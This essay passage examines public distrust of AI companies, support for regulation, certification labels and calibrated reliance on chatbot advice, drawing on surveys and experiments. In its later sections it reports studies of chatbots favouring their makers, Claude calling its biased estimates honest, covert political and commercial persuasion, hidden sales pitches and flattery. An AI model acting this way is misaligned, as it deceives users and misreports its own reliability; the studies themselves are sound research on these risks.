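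If distrust keeps some people from using chatbots, studies of users will underestimate its effect. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 adults distrust AI companies, and that 240 of them use chatbots, compared with 250 of the other 400. That makes 490 users, matching Pew's 49%, and almost half of them distrust the companies. If distrust had no effect, the 600 would use chatbots at the same rate as the 400, 62.5%, which would be 375 people. A researcher who studied only users might find that both groups follow chatbots' answers equally often and conclude that distrust makes no difference, because the study would leave out the 135 people whom distrust kept from using chatbots.

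The people who remain are also unusual, because either their distrust of the companies is too weak to keep them away or they have strong reasons to use chatbots anyway. The same problem affects most of the evidence on how far distrustful people rely on chatbots. Huang and colleagues required recent use of both Chinese and foreign AI, which would exclude anyone who had given up ChatGPT out of distrust. The participants in Liu's experiment had joined an online panel and agreed to take part in a study of AI. To avoid the problem, researchers would have to recruit people before they decide whether to use a chatbot, record what they think of the companies, and follow both those who start and those who never do.

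## What the gap does to demand for oversight

A person who distrusts an AI company but keeps using its chatbot can still ask the government to regulate the company. The translator has good reason to, because she can't find out what happens to her conversations and a regulator could. But she also finds the chatbot useful and may worry that new rules would make it worse or more expensive.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines how both attitudes relate to support for regulation. It uses data from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted between May and July 2023. The sample closely matched the census on age, education, income and several other characteristics.

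### What the AIMS survey asked

Bullock and colleagues combined the answers into six indices, each running from 1 to 7.

| Index | What respondents judged | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies | AI companies in general; whether developers put safety over profits; whether they can control their AI | 3.34 |
| Trust in AI | Chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 |
| Trust in government | Governments' part in AI; whether they have the power to regulate it (two questions) | 4.24 |
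| Perceived risk | Human extinction; harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations | 4.56 |
| Support for slowing AI | Public campaigns and government regulation to slow development | 4.79 |
| Support for bans | Bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres that could train it, and on sentient AI | 4.71 |

On the single questions, trust averaged 3.42 for companies, 3.75 for chatbots and 3.99 for language models. Chatbots scored only a third of a point higher than companies, and both averages were below the midpoint of 4. Wording may explain part of the gap, because respondents rated how much they trusted companies but agreed or disagreed with the statement "I trust chatbots".

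Trust in companies and trust in AI had a correlation of 0.67, so people who trusted one tended to trust the other. People with more of either kind of trust tended to support regulation less. Because the two overlap so much, simple correlations can't show how people who trust only one of them feel about regulation.

### What the regressions found

Bullock and colleagues used regression to separate the attitudes, estimating how much support differs between people who differ in one attitude but match on everything else in the model. Their models also included age, gender, race, income, education, politics and how often people encountered AI. They estimated the equations for slowing AI and for bans together because people who support one tend to support the other.

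The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. The −0.27 in the table below means that if two people differ only in how much they trust companies, the one whose trust is one standard deviation higher should score 0.27 standard deviations lower on support for slowing AI, or about 0.4 points lower on the seven-point scale.

| | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, with risk in the model | Bans, with risk in the model |
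|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Trust in government predicts more support for regulation only in comparisons between people who have the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI. By itself, it had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). People who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, which goes with less support for regulation. The positive effect was smaller (+0.09 for both policies) when Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trusting governments and left out the two about governments' power to regulate.

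### Trusting the AI but not the company

Bullock and colleagues don't say what their models imply for someone who trusts AI and distrusts the companies, but it takes only a little arithmetic to find out. Suppose a person's trust in companies is one standard deviation below average and her trust in AI is one standard deviation above. In the model without perceived risk, her predicted difference from the average is

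slowing AI: +0.27 − 0.37 = −0.10

bans: +0.11 − 0.39 = −0.28.

Her distrust of the companies makes her want more regulation, but her trust in the technology slightly outweighs it. The same sums for other combinations, converted back to the seven-point scale, give these predictions:

| Trust in companies | Trust in AI | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 3.8 | 3.9 |
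| Average | Average | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Low | High | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Low | Low | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The translator belongs in the third row. The bank customer also distrusts the chatbot's answers, which puts him in the fourth, so he should want much more regulation than she does. She is still closer to the average American, who leans towards regulation, than to someone who trusts both the companies and AI.

Adding perceived risk to the model brings her closer to the average. Her predicted difference becomes +0.14 − 0.18 = −0.04 for slowing AI and −0.05 − 0.16 = −0.21 for bans. Which model is better depends on whether distrust or fear came first. If distrust of the companies makes her think AI is dangerous, and that makes her want regulation, then holding risk constant hides part of the effect of distrust. If she distrusts the companies because she was already afraid of AI, the model without risk overstates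 the effect of distrust. The survey measured both at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

The sums are also correct only if distrust of companies adds the same amount of support whatever a person thinks of AI. This condition could be wrong, because someone who thinks AI works very well has more reason to care who controls it. The AIMS data are public, so a researcher could test this by adding the product of the two kinds of trust to the model.

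A bigger problem is that hardly anyone in the survey resembles the person in the example. If both kinds of trust follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.67 means that about 13% of people have above-average trust in AI and below-average trust in companies. But fewer than one in a thousand, or about one respondent in the whole survey, would be at least one standard deviation above average in trust in AI and at least one below in trust in companies. The prediction for her therefore comes almost entirely from other people's answers. For a more typical person with this pattern, half a standard deviation from average on each, the predicted differences are half as large.

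The AIMS survey is also old for this subject. Gottfried and colleagues report that 18% of Americans had ever used ChatGPT as of 2023, and 44% said they used it in 2026. Many AIMS respondents who said they trusted or distrusted chatbots had probably never tried one.

Finally, the survey asked about slowing or banning AI, whereas the translator's complaint is about her data. She could strongly support a law against training models on private conversations without wanting AI to develop more slowly. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that more people chose mandatory safeguards for the most advanced models than chose either no regulation or a ban. The institute's wording of the no-regulation option placed all responsibility on users, which probably made it less attractive.

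### Users and non-users in 2026

More recent polls compare people by how much they use AI. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Government regulation so far | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About right | 15% | 21% | 29% |
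| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were less likely than non-users to say either "too little" or "too much", so they seem more satisfied with current regulation, not more hostile to it. The eight-point difference on "too little" is slightly too small to rule out chance. Party made much more difference, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying "too little".

Other polls find majorities for regulation among people who use AI. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation in December 2025, with majorities among both users and non-users. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation to promote innovation. Half of all respondents were worried about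 AI, as were 48% of those who used it daily.

These polls don't separate the users who distrust AI companies from the rest, but there must be many of them. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts had an unfavourable view of AI companies and 23% a favourable one. In its national survey, 77% said they used AI. If both figures applied to the same population, at least 42% of people would both use AI and dislike the companies. An unfavourable view is also closer to distrust than low confidence is. Navigator concludes that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI.

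In the Washington AI Network survey of late May, daily users preferred an AI chief executive's judgment to their member of Congress's. This doesn't necessarily mean they want less regulation, because the question was about whom to believe. A daily user may think Congress has done too little and also that its members don't understand the technology. Among all adults in the survey, 54% had some or a lot of trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress. AI chief executives were trusted a lot by 13% and not at all by 34%. The network released the results on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

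People in countries where AI use is more common also tend to be more satisfied with its regulation. Across the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation and 43% thought their country's existing laws were sufficient. People in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced ones to use AI regularly (80% compared with 58%) and to consider the safeguards adequate. Using AI may not be the cause of this satisfaction, because the two groups of countries also differ in their laws and in how much people expect to gain from the technology.

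### Whether using a chatbot changes policy views

Users might be more relaxed about regulation because using AI reassured them, or because people who already liked AI were the ones who started using it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that people who used generative AI more often were more opposed to banning AI systems with subjective experience, and either explanation could account for that too.

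Randomly assigning who uses a chatbot can separate the two explanations. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind, run in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts. Everyone completed three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

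Afterwards, those who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to agree that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also more likely to think that people like them would benefit from AI. But they were more supportive of government-funded training for people who want to upgrade their skills. Using the chatbot seems to have shifted their interest from restricting AI towards helping people it might harm.

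This is good evidence that use can reduce demand for restrictions, at least briefly. But the participants answered the policy questions in the same half-hour session, so the effect may have faded by the next day. The control group also had accounts, so the measured effect could be smaller than it would be for complete beginners. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) also cautions that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and more companies adopt it. The experiment didn't measure trust in OpenAI, so it can't show whether people who distrusted the company reacted differently.

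If using AI tools made people 10 percentage points less likely to want limits on AI, the effect would barely show in national polls. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. A 10-point drop among those new users would lower support for limits in the whole population by only 2.2 points, which a single widely reported accident could offset.

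Surveys that interview the same people more than once could show whether their views change after they start using AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and summer of 2026, and the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance. Its report gives this change for the whole group, but not separately for the people who started using AI between the two interviews.

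### Doubts about the regulator

Many people who want regulation doubt that the government can provide it. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, while 59% lacked confidence in companies. The government figure depends partly on wording. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that when people were asked how much they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, 44% answered "a lot" or "some" and 47% had little or no trust.

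At least 26% of Americans must lack confidence in both the companies and the government, since 59% and 67% add up to 126%. The true share is probably much higher, because people who distrust one tend to distrust the other. In the AIMS survey, trust in companies had a correlation of 0.68 with the single question about trusting governments.

The gap could weaken demand for oversight. If the person in the worked example also has trust in government one standard deviation below average, her predicted support falls from −0.10 to −0.33 for slowing AI and from −0.28 to −0.48 for bans. She dislikes the companies' conduct but does not expect regulators to improve it, and she still values the product.

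Democrats have become much more doubtful about the government without losing interest in regulation. The share of them with little or no confidence in it rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats want the government to do more, so many of them must doubt that it will do the job well. The parties probably changed places because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Two of the three AIMS questions about government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and a Democrat could believe that they do while having no confidence in a Republican administration.

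People who doubt the government also have to decide whom to ask for better rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. Russell and colleagues found that 23% of voters trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 25% the Republicans, while most trusted neither party or didn't know. A user who wants her data protected may therefore not know whom to vote for.

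### Safeguards in place of trust

Oversight could also make it safer to rely on a company that people still distrust. Like the security guards in Baier's shop, a law can do this by making misconduct unprofitable. Let g be what a company would gain by breaking a promise, q the chance that a regulator would find out, and F the fine. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

q × F > g.

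Suppose that selling users' conversations would earn a company £50 million and that the fine is £200 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is £40 million, so selling is still profitable. If inspectors raise the chance to 40%, the expected fine is £80 million, and the company does better by keeping its promise not to sell. The translator could then rely on that promise without trusting the company's goodwill. But she would have to believe that the inspectors were competent, and most Americans doubt that.

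The law could protect a user even if she doubted that violations would be discovered, because the company responds to the real chance of getting caught, not to her estimate of it. Medical licensing likewise protects patients who never think about it. A certificate or label, however, can affect a user's reliance only if she notices and believes it.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether such assurances make people more willing to rely on an AI. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting money and having the option to let an adviser invest some of it. One group had an automated adviser with no further description. A second group learned that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser's processes as unbiased, and a third learned that a mathematical proof showed the automated adviser would respect their investment preferences.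 A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

The assurances barely affected trust or any other outcome except how well people thought they understood the adviser. The median investment with the mathematically verified adviser was €65,000, compared with €50,000, but the researchers treat this only as a possible sign of an effect. Participants then learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed, which changed their trust far more than the assurances had. The money was imaginary, though, and people with a real inheritance might read a certificate more carefully.

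Earlier studies disagree about whether labels increase trust. Tausch and colleagues cite research in which seals of approval raised trust in online shops, but also a 2024 study by Wischnewski and others in which AI certification labels had no effect. One possible explanation is a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes the theory differently, with labels working best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme. A label should help to reassure people with very low trust under the first version, but they would largely ignore it under the second.

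Labels may have even less effect on what people think of a company's motives. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) asked people whether AI in cars avoids abusing the information and advantage it has over its users. Calling the technology "trustworthy" did not significantly change their answers. This is unsurprising, since a company that abuses its customers' data can still call itself trustworthy. An independent audit of where the data went would give the translator better evidence, because the company couldn't pass it just by changing how it describes itself.

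She would still need a reason to believe the auditor. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' acceptance of the labels depended largely on whether they trusted how a platform applied them, and that mistakes easily damaged that trust. A certificate for chatbots would face the same problem. People who distrust the companies might dismiss a certificate the companies paid for, and many of the 67% might dismiss one issued by the government.

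A law could also require warning labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested labels on an overly agreeable chatbot. A basic label saying only that the system was AI had no detectable effect on what people thought of it. Even the labels that explained the problem and lowered trust did not make people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot. A rule that only required companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI would therefore probably change very little.

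### Labels that reassure too much

A label could also do harm by making people rely on a chatbot that doesn't deserve it. Suppose that half of all chatbots keep users' data safe, and that a strict test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. The chance that a labelled chatbot is safe is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90.

If a lax test passes 70% of unsafe chatbots, the chance that a chatbot that passes is safe is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 0.58. A user who sees only the label can't tell which test the chatbot passed. If she assumes the test was strict, she will be 90% sure the chatbot is safe when she should be only about 58% sure. Companies with unsafe chatbots would prefer the lax test.

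*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) raises this worry about deceptive or flawed signs of trustworthiness. It calls for research into which signs are reliable, for regulation of their use and for ways to help users judge them more accurately. One aid it describes, showing users how the system turned out for other people, helped them adjust their trust. This information resembles the results that changed people's minds in the investment experiment.

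The experiments so far suggest that most people would barely react to a label, which limits both the harm from a bad label and the benefit from a good one. But if the first version of the tipping-point theory is right, labels most affect people with low trust. People who distrust AI companies would then be the easiest to reassure with a weak certificate.

People can misunderstand what even a strict test covers. The proof in the investment experiment was supposed to guarantee, for example, that the adviser would recommend a low-risk portfolio to every cautious customer. Unlike ordinary testing, which checks a limited number of cases, a proof covers every possible input. But it would not stop the adviser from choosing low-risk funds that earned its owner high fees. Similarly, a certificate for accurate tax answers would not cover what the company does with the translator's conversations. It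 would also apply only to the version the examiners tested, which the company could replace the next day.

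## Whether distrust of the company helps users judge answers

Without a certificate she can rely on, the translator has to decide for herself which of the chatbot's answers to accept. Her distrust of the company could help if it makes her careful about the answers most likely to be wrong. It could also just make her reject more answers, both good and bad.

Calibrated reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Overreliance is accepting incorrect output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. A user who rejects everything never overrelies on the chatbot, but she is still badly calibrated.

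### Two rates

Counting how often people end up with the right answer doesn't show how well they judged the advice, because they may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore used the judge-advisor design, with one answer before the advice and one after. They set aside the questions on which the first answer and the advice agreed, and calculated two rates from the rest:

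relative AI reliance = times the user switched to the AI's right answer / times she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the user kept her own right answer / times she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A perfectly calibrated user would accept 100% of correct answers and reject 100% of wrong ones. A low acceptance rate for correct answers shows underreliance, and a low rejection rate for wrong answers shows overreliance. Other researchers use different measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, finds little research on which ones are valid across fields.

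Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program. They chose the reviews so that the program was right about exactly half. People who saw the advice without an explanation switched to the program's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right (AI reliance) and kept their own answer 71.9% of the time when it was wrong (self-reliance). The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it means that people switched to the program's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. This suggests that they were reluctant to follow any advice, which looks like good judgment if one considers only the cases where the program was wrong.

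If a user switches to the chatbot's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, the rate at which she switches to right advice and the rate at which she rejects wrong advice add up to 100%. General distrust lowers the first rate and raises the second by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. The sum goes above 100% only if she switches more often when the advice is right, either because she can judge the advice or because she knows when her own first answer was a guess.

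### One hundred questions

Suppose the chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions, the translator alone would be right on 60, and their errors are unrelated. If she accepts every answer, she gets 80 right. If distrust of the company makes her reject 30 answers at random and use her own instead, she gets 56 right from the 70 she accepts and 18 from the 30 she answers herself. Her total is then 74, six fewer than if she had accepted every answer.

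If the 30 answers she rejects instead include 15 of the chatbot's 20 errors, only 5 of the 70 she accepts are wrong. She then gets 65 right by accepting the chatbot's answers and 18 by working them out herself, for a total of 83.

| What the translator does | Right answers out of 100 | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 74 | 70% | 30% |
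| Rejects 30, including 15 of the 20 errors | 83 | 81% | 75% |
| Rejects every answer | 60 | 0% | 100% |

Only the third approach meets Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires doing better than both the chatbot alone and the translator alone. Rejecting 30 answers improves on accepting everything only if at least 13 of them are wrong, and a random 30 would include about six wrong answers. In general, she should replace an answer with her own only if she is more likely than the chatbot to be right about that question. That condition gets harder to meet as chatbots improve. If the chatbot were right on 95 questions, rejecting 30 answers would leave her with only 88 right, even if she caught all five errors.

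She could also look answers up instead of guessing. If she checked a random 30 against a source that is always right, she would correct about six errors and finish with 86 correct answers. General distrust can therefore help if it leads her to check, though checking takes time. If the 30 she checked included 15 errors, she would finish with 95 for the same effort. Whether she guesses or looks answers up, distrust of the company is most useful when it helps her identify which answers to doubt.

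### Answers in which the company has an interest

*Can You Trust AI?*, a 2023 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that users should extend their distrust of AI companies to what the companies' products say. Its first example is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which said it didn't know whether Amazon is a monopoly but readily criticised other technology giants. The essay recommends treating a chatbot's travel tips and political information as sceptically as a billboard or a campaign volunteer. That is good advice when a hotel may have paid to be recommended. But if the translator were equally sceptical of the answer about her rent, she would be closer to rejecting answers at random.

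Newer models can also favour their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable each response was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to go easier on their own companies. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this bias for Google, Meta or Alibaba, but they had only about a dozen stories about Alibaba and could have missed a small bias there.

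A user would struggle to spot a chatbot's favouritism towards its maker in a single conversation. In one response, Claude advised a user to keep subscribing to Anthropic after reading about a customer who had waited over a month for help with a bill. That advice may be sensible, and the favouritism becomes clear only when someone compares many responses about many companies.

A company's reputation wouldn't have helped users decide which chatbot to doubt either. In Laughlin's polling, far more Americans distrusted Meta AI than Anthropic, yet Finke and Casper found favouritism in Anthropic's models and not in Meta's. Users who went by reputation would have doubted the wrong chatbot, at least on this subject, and would have done better to ask what each company stood to gain from the answer.

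Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, detected bias by changing one detail of a question and comparing the answers. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that the estimates were biased. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the companies on these results, because they developed most of their tests on Claude and many of the biases were small.

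Coding assistants showed similar favouritism when they graded text. Betley and colleagues gave them answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse in one of two datasets. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

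An investor who distrusts a chatbot's maker could instead ask a chatbot whose maker has no stake in the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI. This wouldn't help much if she wants to know whether there is an AI bubble, since every AI company would prefer investors to stay calm. Distrust of the company also wouldn't warn her about biases that serve no company. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models' estimates shifted towards that side.

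### Sponsored recommendations

Advertising gives companies an interest in many more answers. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and Google had already added them to the AI summaries in its search results. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes ChatGPT's adverts as separate units that may appear below answers for users on the free and Go plans. A user can ignore an advert below an answer more easily than a sponsored recommendation inside one.

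Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well people resist recommendations inside the answer. They had 2,012 regular readers of ebooks choose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

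| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

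Most people missed even the open sales pitch, and only 22% reported noticing any bias. Those who did notice could usually tell which books the chatbot favoured, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious. Hiding the pitch made it harder to detect but also less effective, so a company that hid it would lose some sales.

The labels showed people exactly which recommendations to doubt, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, and these books should have been as good as the others on average. Learning about the sponsorship afterwards made some people value their book less. The share who preferred it to a $1 bonus fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion.

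A flight that costs twice as much as a similar one would better test whether people resist bad advice. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier study in which most of 23 models recommended such a flight after gentle instructions to favour a sponsor. That study tested whether models would make the recommendation, whereas Salvi and colleagues tested whether people would follow one. Multiplying the two results would not reliably estimate how many travellers would overpay, because prices are easier to compare than the quality of two novels.

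### Slanted political answers

Users may not change their minds even when they don't notice a chatbot's political slant. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

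Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), compared with 21 points (0.36 standard deviations) for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

The result is reassuring about slanted remarks in everyday use, but it depends on how often people raised the topic. Someone who mainly asked for recipes and help with emails would have seen few of the arguments, so covert slant could have more effect on people who often discuss politics. One percentage point could also decide a close election if a widely used chatbot argued for the same side with everyone.

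Commercial slant probably works differently. One slanted answer may be enough to sway a shopper, who has already raised the topic, may have no firm opinion and is about to choose. That may be why the chatbot in Salvi's experiment had such a large effect, although it was openly selling in most groups and the two experiments measured different things.

A chatbot's usual political leaning seems to affect users' views less than instructions to persuade do. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models changed people's views when researchers told them to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they answered in their usual way. A user who distrusts the company's politics therefore has more reason to worry about hidden instructions than about the slight leanings of an ordinary answer, though hidden instructions are also harder to discover.

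### Flattery

A company that benefits when people keep talking to its chatbot has a reason to let the chatbot flatter them. Flattery is hard to guard against because it makes the chatbot seem more trustworthy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than less flattering ones. They also trusted the flattering model's ability and integrity more.

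*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that participants trusted an AI designed to be objective less than an ordinary one, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26, and considered it less respectful. Their ratings of the ordinary AI did not differ significantly from those of two deliberately sycophantic versions. People may therefore regard a fair amount of agreement as normal politeness and notice only when it is missing.

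Misleading arguments can increase trust too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told some models to argue for the theory and others to argue against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward than people who heard the case against it.

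On such questions, a user's knowledge of the company's motives could guide her better than her impression of the answer. If the chatbot calls the translator's business plan excellent, she may feel that it understands her. Remembering that the company wants her to come back gives her a reason to ask what a sceptical bank manager would say about the plan. But it doesn't give her a reason to doubt the chatbot if it tells her the plan won't work.

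### Warnings about motives

Telling users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can make them more resistant. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. Without a label, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, they moved 13.1 points. People who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, moved only 6.3 points.

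The AI label probably failed because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98% or 99% said so afterwards. The instructions gave them new information about what this particular chatbot was meant to get from them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure depends on what the organisation running the chatbot reports, so a user who distrusts that organisation might want an auditor to confirm it.

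A more general warning can also make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a language model argued against most participants' political views. Some participants first read a warning that such models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which way the model would argue made no significant difference.

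Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant. People can therefore become warier in one conversation without trusting AI less in general. This suggests that someone could keep trusting a chatbot on most subjects and still resist it when they suspect a motive.

Neither experiment shows that warnings improve calibration. The models were always used to persuade people, so the researchers couldn't test whether warned participants would also resist accurate and helpful advice. If a warning makes people discount good and bad arguments equally, it works like the random rejections in the worked example. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning without making them more sceptical of everything.

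Warnings about money raise the same difficulty. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advert for a product users had asked about made them trust the AI less, because it seemed less neutral. Lower trust would help users if the recommendation was poor, but hurt them if the advertised product was the best one.

A user can sometimes get a better answer without judging whether the first one was slanted. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short prompts that users can add to their questions. The most effective one, which asked for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The prompt protects only people who already suspect sponsorship, and companies could presumably train their models to favour sponsors in tables too.

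### Explanations, uncertainty and feedback

Designers have tried to improve calibration by having AI systems explain their advice. In the hotel review experiment, half of the participants saw which words had most influenced the program. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9%, compared with 29.6% for the group without explanations. Self-reliance was 69.5% with explanations and 71.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two rates added up to 108% with explanations and 101% without, which is some improvement in judgment. After seeing the advice, people with explanations became 2.5 points more accurate, while those without them became 1.6 points less accurate.

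Other experiments give weaker support for explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). These results do not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because explanations did not have significantly different effects on how often people followed right and wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people correctly switched to the AI's answer more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But explanations with examples also made people less likely to keep their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

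Srinivasan and Thomason proposed showing explanations only when a user's trust is low, which they expected to reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance. The drawback for someone who distrusts the company is that the company would decide when her trust was too low and then show her a plausible argument for accepting the answer. If her doubt was justified, the explanation could lead her to drop it.

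According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), prompts that make people think before accepting advice, called "cognitive forcing functions", reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Rejecting a correct recipe would do the translator little harm, whereas accepting a wrong tax rule could cost her a thousand pounds. For a doctor who might ignore a correct cancer diagnosis, underreliance could be the more harmful mistake.

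Users could use a chatbot's stated uncertainty to decide which answers to doubt, provided that it is wrong more often when it sounds unsure. If the chatbot expressed doubt about 30 answers, including 15 of its 20 errors, the translator could use those doubts to reach 83 right answers. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations that varied with the AI's confidence improved reliance, while ordinary ones made it worse. But a chatbot's account of its own reliability can mislead. In the giraffe test, Claude repeatedly described its estimates as honest while revising them in the direction that helped the good cause.

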